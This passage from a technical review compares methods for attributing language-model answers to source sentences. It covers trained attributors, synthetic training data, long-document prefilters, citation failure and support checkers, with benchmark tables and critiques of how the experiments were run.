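| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.302 | 0.257 | 0.407 |
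| GPT-4o | 0.380 | 0.523 | 0.430 | 0.328 | 0.415 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.514 | 0.560 | 0.449 | 0.483 | 0.501 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.478 | 0.402 | 0.608 |
| DecompTune, 7 billion | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.462 | 0.492 | 0.642 |
| DecompTune, 14 billion | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.455 | 0.520 | 0.650 |

The embedding method matches a language model's hidden states, and the attention method uses the model's attention to source words. Both do much worse than the best language models on the two multi-hop datasets. On Verifiability, where answers stay close to the source, both methods beat GPT-4o and come within 0.04 of GPT-4.1-mini. These results fit the idea that language models help most when evidence must be combined.

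GPT-4o is an exception, because it scored slightly below the embedding method on MuSiQue. Its citations there were nearly all correct, with a precision of 0.979, but its recall was only 0.236. Dividing recall by precision, as before, shows that it returned about one sentence for every four it should have returned. Claude Sonnet 4 returned about one for every three, and GPT-4.1-mini about three for every four. The prompt asks for one citation per unit, so a model that treats a short answer as a single unit will cite only one sentence. Much of the difference between these models seems to come from whether they spelled out the intermediate steps.

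### Problems with the comparison

The main tables include no attributor based on BM25 or a cross-encoder. BM25 appears only in a side test, where it is used to shorten long documents. In the test by Ramu and colleagues, the cross-encoder MonoT5 reached an F1 of 0.62 on Verifiability with one sentence, which would be the best score in the Verifiability column above. The two experiments may have used different samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a cross-encoder could well have had the best score on Verifiability if the tables had included one. It is less likely to have done so on QASPER, where MonoT5 reached only 0.31.

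The trained models also had an advantage over everything else in the table, because they were tuned on the training portions of all four datasets. Supervised fine-tuning alone left the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.404, about the same as with prompting. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded matches with the kind of labels used in the test, then added 0.238. The model may have learned to combine evidence, but it could also have learned how many sentences annotators tend to mark. Training a model with the same rewards but without decomposition would help to separate these two explanations, but Balasubramaniam and colleagues do not report such a model.

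A further problem with MuSiQue is that Balasubramaniam and colleagues prompted a language model to pick out its correct sentences, telling it to include at least one from every paragraph. If they labelled the test questions the same way, a high score means agreement with another language model.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the embedding and attention methods by 0.05 to 0.10 on two summarisation datasets that were not in its training data, one of government reports and one of research papers. A language-model judge scored the citations. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the trained model by a wider margin on most measures. For example, the judge accepted 80 percent of Claude's citations for the research papers and 56 percent of the trained model's. Some of what the model learned evidently carried over to new tasks, but it no longer outperformed Claude.

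### When two measures disagree

Balasubramaniam and colleagues scored all six datasets with GPT-4.1 as judge. It received the question, the part of the answer and the citations, but not the document. One score is the share of citations that support the answer at least partly, and the other rates how well the whole list supports it. The order changes a good deal:

| Attributor | Exact-match F1 | Each citation, judged | Whole list, judged |
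|---|---|---|---|
| DecompTune, 7 billion | 0.642 | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.608 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.501 | 0.819 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o | 0.415 | 0.665 | 0.556 |
| Attention | 0.394 | 0.660 | 0.568 |
| Embeddings | 0.370 | 0.649 | 0.559 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores well below the trained model on exact matches of whole citation lists, but well above it on single citations. Part of this reversal comes from the two summarisation datasets, which have no exact-match scores. On the four datasets with both scores, Claude's lead on single citations shrinks from 0.107 to about 0.055, and the trained model leads by about 0.086 on whole lists. This means Claude's citations were more often good, but its lists were less often complete. Which model is better depends on whether a reader would rather follow a useless link or miss a necessary one.

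The two measures also disagree about individual sentences, in both directions. On Verifiability, 49 percent of Claude's citations matched a sentence that annotators had marked, but the judge accepted 93 percent. Some of the unmatched citations were probably good evidence that annotators had not marked. The judge was also lenient, because it accepted partial support.

On MuSiQue, 89 percent of the trained model's citations matched the correct sentences, but the judge accepted only 63 percent. A likely reason is that a linking sentence looks irrelevant by itself. "*The Great Gatsby* was narrated by Nick Carraway" hardly seems to support "F. Scott Fitzgerald" until it is read with the other sentence. If so, judging citations one by one undervalues the linking sentences that make multi-hop attribution difficult.

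The judge's errors are probably too small to explain gaps of this size. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person reviewed two samples of 1,000 of a language model's judgments about single pieces of evidence, and agreed with 91 percent of one sample and 88 percent of the other. The disagreements didn't consistently favour any of the systems tested. However, *AuthTrace* used a different judge and task, and a reviewer who sees a verdict first may be inclined to accept it.

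The wording of the judge's task also matters. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six language models judge whether sources were relevant to a claim and whether they supported it. The models disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about support. They disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. With the same judges, a score based on support therefore seems more consistent than one based on relevance.

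### Writing questions to fit the evidence

Training an attributor takes many examples with known evidence, and asking a language model to label the evidence produces noisy data. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) presents SynQA, a method that starts with the evidence, so it doesn't have to be found afterwards. SynQA takes sentences from Wikipedia and has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a question and answer that those sentences support. For multi-hop examples, it follows links from one article to another and asks the model for a question that needs every sentence in the chain. It then adds up to three similar articles as distractors.

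Radevski and colleagues used about a million of these examples to train a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. They compared it with E5, a dual encoder that took the question and answer together as its query and returned every sentence above a similarity threshold. These are F1 scores out of 100, with the QuAC and CoQA questions rewritten to make sense outside their conversations:

| Attributor | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
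|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 encoder | 50.9 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 24.4 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 82.6 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 1B, trained on model-labelled evidence | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B, trained with SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |

Prompted language models with at least 7 billion parameters beat the encoder on all four datasets. The 1-billion-parameter model did worse than the encoder on all four until it was trained, so being a language model was not enough on its own.

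Nearly every method struggled on HotpotQA, the multi-hop test. Llama 70B led the E5 encoder by 33 points, compared with 45 on SQuAD. Llama's precision was 87.6 but its recall was only 37.5. GPT-4o and Claude showed the same pattern in the DecompTune tests. E5 had higher recall, at 41.4, but only about one in eight of the sentences it returned was correct. SynQA training raised recall to 69.4 and precision to 89.6, which is good evidence that even a small model can learn to return the linking sentence.

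The SynQA examples resemble HotpotQA, since both use Wikipedia and can span several articles. Training on human labels from SQuAD and HotpotQA gave even better results on HotpotQA than training on SynQA, with an F1 of up to 86.1, but worse results on QuAC and CoQA.

The full test covers six datasets, but Radevski and colleagues report encoder scores for only the four above. On the other two, the conversational datasets OR-QuAC and DoQA, the SynQA model scored 94.0 and 90.2, ahead of every prompted model. The closest scored 89.6 and 85.1. Across all six datasets, the SynQA model lost only on CoQA, which draws on stories, school exams and news. None of these comparisons includes a cross-encoder or an encoder trained on the same million examples, so they show that training helps but not that the trained model has to be a language model.

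### Do better citations help people check answers?

Radevski and colleagues also asked 12 people to judge whether answers were correct according to a source text. Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order:

| Highlights in the source | Average time per answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the untrained Llama 1B | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
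| From Llama 1B trained with SynQA | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved about 23 seconds per answer, or 14 percent. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with no highlights. If each person judged the same number of answers, the smallest counts that fit the accuracy percentages are 111 correct out of 132 without highlights and 114 with good ones.

Bad highlights had a more worrying effect: they saved 8 seconds but lowered accuracy by 7 points, presumably because people trusted them and skipped the sentence that mattered. The sample is too small to show whether this effect is real. If it is, an attributor that finds only one of several necessary sentences could leave a reader worse off than having no attributor, because the highlighted sentence looks like all the evidence.

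### Rebuilding the answer from its sources

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a short computer program that builds each answer sentence from numbered source sentences, using operations such as paraphrasing, compressing and merging. For post-hoc attribution, the model receives the finished answer and writes a program that would reproduce it. The source sentences that the program uses become the citations. For "The trial had mixed results", the program might merge source sentences [2] and [3] and then compress the merged sentence.

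They tested this on LFQA, a set of long answers for which people had marked the relevant source sentences. These are F1 scores out of 100:

| Attributor | Matched sentence by sentence | Pooled over the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Prompted language model | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| GenerationPrograms | 47.4 | 46.7 |

Some of this large gap seems to come from a fault in the baselines. Similarity methods score far above 0.1 on every other dataset discussed here. The score rises to 9.6 when all citations for an answer are pooled, so the method may have attached some correct sentences to the wrong parts of the answer. The figure of 47.4 is also odd, because Wan and colleagues report it with a precision of 53.4 and a recall of 37.3, which have a harmonic mean of 43.9. Averaging F1 over individual sentences cannot give a higher number than that, so at least one of the three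 figures must be wrong or come from a different set of sentences.

Comparing the two language-model methods is more useful because both can read the answer and the sources together. Asking the model for a program worked far better than asking it for citations. As with DecompTune, the improvement came from making the model spell out how the evidence produces the answer. The reconstructed answers were only partly faithful to the originals, scoring 50.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Some programs therefore cite the sources for a similar answer rather than the exact one.

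Wan and colleagues say that their method cannot do multi-hop inference because its operations only manipulate text. It can merge [2] and [3], but none of its operations can divide 8 by 20.

### Recent models against a proper search system

*Understanding before verifying* compares a language model with BM25 and a cross-encoder, which DecompTune does not. The task is to check whether a scholarly paper supports what another paper says about it. Annotators marked an average of 7.3 evidence sentences per claim, some of them redundant. The search system used BM25 to fetch up to 1,000 sentences from the cited paper, reordered them with a small cross-encoder and kept 25. GPT-5-mini read the whole paper and returned at most ten sentences.

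| Evidence finder | Claim used as the query | Recall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and cross-encoder | Original | 38% | 0.46 |
| BM25 and cross-encoder | Rewritten | 45% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | Original | 50% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini | Rewritten | 64% | 0.81 |

GPT-5-mini has a clearly higher mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. It also finds more of the evidence with fewer than half as many sentences. A stronger cross-encoder might narrow the gap. Still, this is the best evidence so far for Ramu and colleagues' claim about method, because the model read the full document and was compared with a serious competitor.

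The rewriting step removes material that the cited paper isn't expected to support, makes "The study" the subject, and joins the remaining points with "and" in one sentence. Joining the points is the opposite of decomposition. Rewriting helped GPT-5-mini about twice as much as it helped the search system, which suggests that a capable model can handle several points at once if the claim states them clearly.

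Better recall did not steadily improve the verdicts. Nine small classifiers judged the claims from each set of evidence. Their average score stayed between 0.43 and 0.44 for the first three rows of the table, then rose to 0.55 for the last row, the same as with evidence chosen by people. Finding a little more of the missing evidence may not help until the set is nearly complete. The better search, which reads the full paper, cost about one US cent per claim, or roughly $100 for 10,000 claims.

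The gap is even larger for abstractive text. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) matched sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries to the chapters they describe. On four novels, with 172 matches that two annotators agreed on, a word-counting method had an F1 of 22 and an embedding method had 25. Eleven language models scored between 70 and 88, with GPT-5.2 at 83 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88. Summary sentences rarely repeat a chapter's wording, so this is close to the worst case for matching.

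However, the baselines were weak. Each could assign only one chapter to a sentence, even when the sentence covered several, and each represented a chapter of several thousand words as a single vector. The novels are also old and famous enough that the models may have learned the plots in training. The models received the full summary with one chapter at a time, so their success came from judging each chapter well, not from seeing the whole book at once.

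Spelling out the steps can also make citations less accurate, because some steps have no source. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested citations for answers about video and audio, with models including two versions of Gemini 3. Adding citations afterwards helped on questions about what a recording showed. But it lowered precision on questions that needed background knowledge and deduction, because models made up visual evidence for steps they had only inferred. The division behind the 40 percent claim is also an inferred step, and a system that must cite something for every unit will still attach a sentence to it.

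## What changes when the document is long?

Suppose the drug trial report ran to 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, with 4,000 sentences of 25 tokens each. The evidence for the 40 percent claim would still be two sentences, but they could be a hundred pages apart, and many more sentences would resemble the claim without supporting it. A language model might also overlook text in its input, and every reading would cost money. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, filtering the document down to a short list of sentences saves money and removes distractions, but it may remove one of the two supporting sentences.

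### Near-matches and scattered evidence

The NoLiMa benchmark (short for "no literal matching") tests whether models can find information without matching words. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), each test hides an informative sentence in a long irrelevant text and pairs it with a question that uses different words. The hidden sentence might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

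*UNREAL* (2026) used NoLiMa to compare two kinds of filler, with the passage that held the answer always present. Retrieved passages lowered scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew as more were added. The harm therefore depends on the content of the extra text as well as its length. This is also a problem for prefilters, because a list chosen by similarity is short but full of near-matches.

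Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured how widely evidence is scattered:

> dispersion = non-evidence text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all non-evidence text

Dispersion is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if it stretches from the beginning of the document to the end. If [2] were the 200th of the 4,000 sentences and [3] the 3,400th, dispersion measured in sentences would be 3,199 / 3,998 = 0.8. This distance doesn't affect a retriever that scores each sentence separately, but a language model has to connect the "it" in [3] with a drug named much earlier.

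Qin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The evidence typically made up less than 1 percent of the document, and it was all in one block for only 11 percent of questions. For the same task, predicted scores were lower at the 75th percentile of document length than at the 25th, by 1.1 points when the evidence was fairly close together and by 2.0 points when it was spread out. The 2.0-point decline is modest, though Qin and colleagues call it sharp. They scored only the answers, and a model can answer correctly without being able to cite all its evidence.

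### Evidence in different words

Length does much more damage when the evidence and the question use different words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives accuracy percentages for two small models on NoLiMa and on an ordinary question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
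| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B kept 88 percent of its 4,000-token score on ordinary questions but only 13 percent on NoLiMa. Locating [3] in a long report would be more like NoLiMa, because [3] shares no content words with the claim.

Some larger models do far better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens, and required models to cite the lines behind their answers. In one version, the question is who cannot eat Brandade. The text contains one sentence saying that a character is vegan and another saying that Brandade is a fish dish. GPT-5 cited the first sentence 95 percent of the time and the second 99 percent, and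 Gemini 3 Flash cited both more than 99 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 65 percent of the time and the second 21 percent. It may have left out the second because it had already learned in training what Brandade contains, but that can't explain why it left out the first, since only the text could show that the character was vegan.

Length can also hurt performance when the model has no trouble finding the evidence, as *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) tested a task closer to attribution, in which models had to pick out the sentences relevant to a given aspect of a document. They did best on documents of up to 25 sentences, and their success rate dropped sharply beyond 100. Smaller models had particular trouble with sentences in the middle or towards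 the end.

### What the reading costs

Suppose an answer about the 100,000-token report has 20 information units. An attributor could read the whole document again for each unit, read it once for all of them, or use a prefilter that picks 100 sentences per unit:

| Method | Calculation | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document for each unit | 20 × 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Whole document once | 1 × 100,000 | 100,000 |
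| Prefilter for each unit | 20 × 100 × 25 | 50,000 |

These figures exclude the instructions, the answer and the model's output. The prefilter reduces the text to be read by a factor of 40 compared with reading the whole document separately for each unit, but only by half compared with reading it once for all the units. Most of the reduction therefore comes from checking the units together. But the model then has to look for 20 things at once, and it may miss some.

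The prefilter saves more computation than the token counts suggest. In the standard design, a language model compares each token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One full reading takes about 100,000² / 2 = 5 billion comparisons. The 20 short lists take 20 × 2,500² / 2 = 62.5 million, or 80 times fewer. However, a system can store the model's internal state after one reading and reuse it for each unit, so repeated reading takes much less computation than the table suggests.

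Searching only the passages that the system retrieved to write the answer takes even less compute. *MegaMem* (2026) does this, and its attribution step cuts the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31. But this step can only remove sources, so it can't cite a supporting document that the retriever missed.

### What a prefilter loses

Keeping 100 of 4,000 sentences discards 97.5 percent of the document, and an answer that needs several sentences is fully supported only if all of them are kept. If each necessary sentence has a 90 percent chance of being kept, independently of the others, the chance of keeping all of them is 81 percent for two sentences and 66 percent for four.

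Banerjee and colleagues measured this loss on 2,255 questions that each needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. They divided the articles into 6,296 passages and ranked them by vector similarity to the question. The top ten passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82 percent of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19 percent. Even the top 100 included them all for only 71 percent. A post-hoc attributor should do better, because it searches one document rather than 609 and can search for the finished answer as well as the question.

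Their NoLiMa test is closer to the single-document case. In the million-character text with two relevant sentences, the retriever had to return 920 lines to guarantee that it included both. Those lines came to about 217,000 characters, more than a fifth of the text. A filter that had to keep this much text would save much less than the table above suggests, though NoLiMa is designed to be hard for similarity search.

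A prefilter also removes context, which can include the identity of the document. For example, a paragraph about evaluation measures rarely includes the names of the paper's authors. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues gave models eleven research papers and asked questions that each identified one paper by an author's name or a few words from its title. On the 38 answerable questions, five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 out of 1 when they had the full papers. With three retrieved paragraphs, their best scores were between 0.51 and 0.57.

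Balasubramaniam and colleagues tested a prefilter on post-hoc attribution. They sorted examples from all their datasets into ten equal groups by length and used BM25 to cut the documents to 10,000 or 15,000 characters, about 100 or 150 sentences. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained. As in their main tests, a language-model judge scored both single citations and whole lists of them.

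On long documents, the prefilter raised both models' scores for individual citations, but GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the whole list of citations fell, probably because of lost recall. With fewer near-matches in the input, the model picks fewer bad citations, but it can't cite a sentence that the filter has removed. If the filter keeps only one of two necessary sentences, the model can cite that one correctly and still leave the answer half supported.

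The trained model's whole-list scores held steady or rose. It had started slightly behind GPT-4.1-mini on this measure at every length, so perhaps it was already missing some of the sentences that the filter removed. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that language-model attribution can scale to long documents when combined with search. Their results support this for the quality of single citations, but GPT-4.1-mini's evidence became less complete.

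### When to read everything

*VELD-QA* (2026) compared reading a whole document with reading the three pages a retriever ranked highest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered more accurately with the whole document. They gained 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones. The choice made no clear difference for GPT-5.5. The other five models did worse with the whole document, by 3.4 to 13.3 points.

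Even the best whole-document results were 2.3 to 4.8 points below what the models achieved with only the correct pages. Retrieval reduced the strong models' accuracy only when it missed one of those pages, but it reduced Gemini's accuracy even when it found them all. The main danger of a prefilter for a strong model is therefore that it may omit evidence, while a weaker model is also easily distracted by irrelevant pages that the filter lets through.

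Filtering a long text down to selected passages doesn't always help smaller models, however. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on questions about facts scattered through long texts. All three scored slightly higher with the full text than with passages chosen by word matching (by 0.025 to 0.041 F1, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the margins of error overlapped. Word matching may also have been a poor filter.

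These tests scored answers, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution. But with the cost figures, they suggest that if the document fits in the input, a strong model should read all of it once for all the units. A prefilter makes more sense for a weaker model or a document that exceeds the input limit, and it should list more candidates than the expected amount of evidence would suggest.

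### Citing while writing or retrieving afterwards

An older set of experiments already showed a difference between strong and weak models. For the LAB benchmark in *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann and colleagues collected six tasks, including questions about research papers, claims about contracts and summaries of government reports. The documents averaged between 1,300 and 8,500 words depending on the task, so even the longest group would fill only about a tenth of a 100,000-token input. Five models wrote answers and cited paragraphs or sentences. In a variant, the models received only ten retrieved segments of the document. In the post-hoc version, a conventional retriever looked for evidence once the answer was finished. These are average scores for evidence quality, out of 100:

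| Model | Cites while writing | Cites from ten segments | Retriever afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 67.5 | 57.2 |
| Mistral | 26.3 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
| LongChat | 10.5 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

LongChat and Mistral, the two small models without task-specific training, cited so badly that the retriever easily beat them. Buchmann and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following, which is a problem at any document length. Flan-T5 was also small, but after fine-tuning it had the best scores in the table.

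GPT-4's average lead of 13 points over the retriever comes largely from one task about the findings of medical studies, where GPT-4 scored 64 and the retriever 24. That task has an average of 1.1 correct paragraphs per question, but the retriever always returned two. When only one paragraph is correct, returning two limits F1 to 0.67. Without this task, the average lead shrinks to about 8 points.

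Cutting the document to ten segments improved the citations of GPT-3.5, Mistral and LongChat but not those of GPT-4 or Flan-T5. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that removing parts of a coherent document can make the rest harder to follow.

Buchmann and colleagues also looked for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook information halfway through a long input. They found little sign of it in the citations, since the positions of the cited passages mostly matched those of the correct ones. The exception was the government reports, where every model favoured the beginning, but the labels for that task were weak because they came from using BM25 to match summary sentences to paragraphs. The answers, though, tended to get worse the later the evidence appeared in the document.

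LAB did not test a language model as a post-hoc attributor. Buchmann and colleagues left this test out to save computation and argued that it would not change their main claims.

Saxena and colleagues compared adding citations after an answer is written with adding them during generation, using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, in almost all their systems. On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, their most elaborate post-hoc method covered 78 percent of the correct citations, and the generation-time equivalent covered 65 percent. Both scored only 12 percent for correctness, so most of their citations probably did not match the correct ones.

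Retrieval mattered more than whether the model cited while writing or afterward. When the model cited while writing, adding retrieval raised coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11 to 58 percent and correctness on FEVER from 27 to 77 percent. But in LAB, small models gained the most from shorter inputs, so the result may not carry over to models that can search a long document well by themselves.

### How large a passage to cite

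Long documents also give models a reason to cite single sentences, since readers then have less to look through. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* tested citations of different sizes on LongBench-Cite with four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model received the whole document, divided into numbered segments of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and could cite only whole segments. Larger segments bring in more text, so the analysis compared only statements with about the same total number of cited sentences.

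Citation scores were generally lowest with single-sentence segments and usually peaked with segments of four to eight sentences, about the length of a paragraph. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, its citation F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence segments and 0.67 with eight-sentence segments. The best segment length was four sentences for questions that combined facts from several places and 16 for summaries of government reports. The correctness of the answers barely changed.

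Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, because precision counts a segment as correct if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites 16 sentences, of which two are relevant. Cited separately, they have a precision of 2/16, or 0.125. Cited as two eight-sentence segments with one relevant sentence each, they have a precision of 1, although the reader has the same text to read. The paper acknowledges this bias but argues that a model able to pinpoint evidence would cite only the relevant sentences.

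Recall is better evidence, because it measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement. For the 120-billion-parameter model, recall was highest with eight-sentence segments and fell with 16. Eight-sentence segments probably did better than shorter ones because single sentences often depend on their neighbours. If [2] and [3] were in the same paragraph, one citation would cover both the name of the drug and the fall in deaths.

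All of these citations came from models that cited as they wrote, and the paper leaves post-hoc systems for future work. A post-hoc attributor could combine citation sizes by first finding the right paragraph and then highlighting the supporting sentences within it, so that the reader sees the evidence at once but still has its context.

### Correct answers with missing citations

When a citation does not support an answer, either the answer or the citation may be at fault. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls it a response failure when the answer is wrong or has no support in the sources, so that no set of citations could fully support it. In a citation failure, the answer is good and the evidence exists, but the model does not cite all of it. In the paper's example, a model is asked when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.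 One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model gives this date but cites only the second document, its answer is correct but its citation is incomplete.

The distinction is useful for post-hoc attribution because searching the document again can repair only a citation failure. After a response failure, the attributor should return nothing for the unsupported claim.

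Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 language models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and measured recall only where the model had answered correctly. They compared these models with BM25 and with Dragon, a dual encoder, both of which searched with the question and the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of the necessary documents that each system cited:

| System | One document needed | Two to four needed |
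|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 98.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 99.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 |
| BM25 | 98.5 | 48.7 |
| Dragon | 99.4 | 70.4 |

All of these systems could easily cite a single document, but when the answer depended on several, they often cited too few, and even GPT-5.2 left out about one in eight. Most of the models were more likely to miss documents from early steps in the reasoning, such as the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. Each input had only 20 short documents, about 1,700 words in total, so citation failure is not just a result of length.

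With longer inputs, models still often answer correctly without citing all the evidence. For each of 50 questions in the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, models also received the articles with the evidence plus 20 unrelated ones, about 241,000 characters in all. GPT-5 answered 86 percent of the questions correctly but gave a correct answer with complete citations for only 28 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82 and 8 percent. The scoring is strict, since a model has to cite every line that the annotations list, even if some are redundant.

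The same problem appears when documents are page images. *CiteVQA* (2026) found that 20 models often answered correctly but cited the wrong place. Their answers were about as accurate with several documents as with one, but their citations became much less reliable.

Evidence scores for short retrieved lists can hide these failures. When Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the top four passages, it received full marks for its citations on 38 percent of questions, slightly more than the 36 percent it achieved with the full articles. Yet those four passages included all the necessary facts for only 14 percent of questions. The scoring ignored any fact that the retriever had missed, so a system can receive full marks even when half of the evidence never reached the model.

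Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to repair citation failures by combining methods. Retrievers were relatively good at finding documents from early steps, because they searched with the question as well as the answer. Methods that use a model's attention worked best when the answer appeared word for word in a document. A weighted sum of the scores from these methods and the model's own confidence in its citations had the highest average for all six models they tried, improving on the model's own citations by at least 5 percent. On research papers and government reports, though, attention alone was sometimes as good or better. On the reports, the methods tended to find the same passages, so combining them added little.

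## Can a language model tell that a document does not support a claim?

A single passage can be enough to show that a document supports a claim, but showing that it doesn't requires checking the whole document, because the evidence might be in any sentence. A checker that has read only a shortlist of passages can therefore confirm that the document supports a claim, but if it finds no support, it can only report that the shortlist doesn't support the claim.

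This limits any system that first finds candidate passages and then has a judge check claims against them. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, and the document supports 900 of them. The finder retrieves complete evidence for 75 percent of the supported claims, and the judge never makes a mistake. The judge passes 675 claims and rejects the other 225 supported ones because it did not receive complete evidence for them. It also rejects the 100 unsupported claims, so 225 of its 325 warnings are false, and a better judge wouldn't prevent them.

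If a recall of 0.75 means that the finder retrieves the evidence for three quarters of the supported claims, such a system can wrongly flag at most a quarter of them. It may flag fewer, since the finder may have retrieved a second statement of the same fact that nobody counted. But recall usually counts sentences, and then the share can be higher. If every claim needs two sentences and the finder misses one of them for half the claims, recall is still 0.75, but up to half of the supported claims can be wrongly flagged.

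### A claim that is almost right

Suppose the answer about the drug trial now reads, "The drug reduced mortality in patients over 50 by 40 percent." Sentence [3] gives deaths only for people over 65, and the report has no figures for those between 50 and 65, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The table compares this version of the answer with others, using the same BM25 settings as before.

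| Claim | BM25 scores of [1], [2] and [3] | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality fell by 40 percent in older patients | 0.56, 1.34, 0 | Supported by [2] and [3] |
| Mortality fell by 60 percent in older patients | 0.56, 1.34, 0 | Contradicted by [3], read with [2] |
| Mortality fell by 40 percent in patients over 50 | 0.56, 1.34, 0.37 | Neither supported nor contradicted |
| The trial took place in Denmark | 0.56, 0, 0.37 | Neither supported nor contradicted |

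These scores apply when the first three claims use the wording "The drug reduced mortality in …". The ranking does not reveal a problem with any of the last three claims. The over-50 version matches [3] better than the correct version does because it shares the word "over" with [3], and the Denmark claim matches [3] because both contain "took".

A judge can return a verdict instead of a ranking. AttrScore, a checker that Li and colleagues describe, has three labels: attributable, extrapolatory (the source gives too little backing) and contradictory. The over-50 claim is extrapolatory, so a reader would look for another source. The 60 percent claim is contradictory, so a reader would correct the number. Judges can easily confuse these two labels. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, tells its judge never to treat missing information as refutation.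 Without that rule, a naive judge counts missing information as error and inflates the number of false claims.

Models can also mistakenly accept a passage because it is on the right subject, as a retriever can. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real legal citations by replacing the case or by changing only the page within the same case. When models missed a wrong page, they had accepted the citation because its topic matched. When prompted to check that the cited page supported the claim, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

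### How support checkers work

TRUE, one of the older support checkers, is an entailment model, which is a language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts labelled by whether the second follows from the first. It takes the passage first and the claim second. The order matters because "The trial enrolled 412 patients" entails "The trial enrolled patients", but not the other way around.

MiniCheck checks claims with a small model trained for the task on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. A general language model can also check claims if the prompt describes the task. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) gives such models four options: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text.

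The usual score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as follows:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that passes everything scores 50 percent, however rare unsupported claims are. Ordinary accuracy would reward it for the supported majority.

In 2024, Buchmann and colleagues had two people label 200 items from each of three datasets to choose a checker for their long-document benchmark. The table gives accuracy, then balanced accuracy, in percent.

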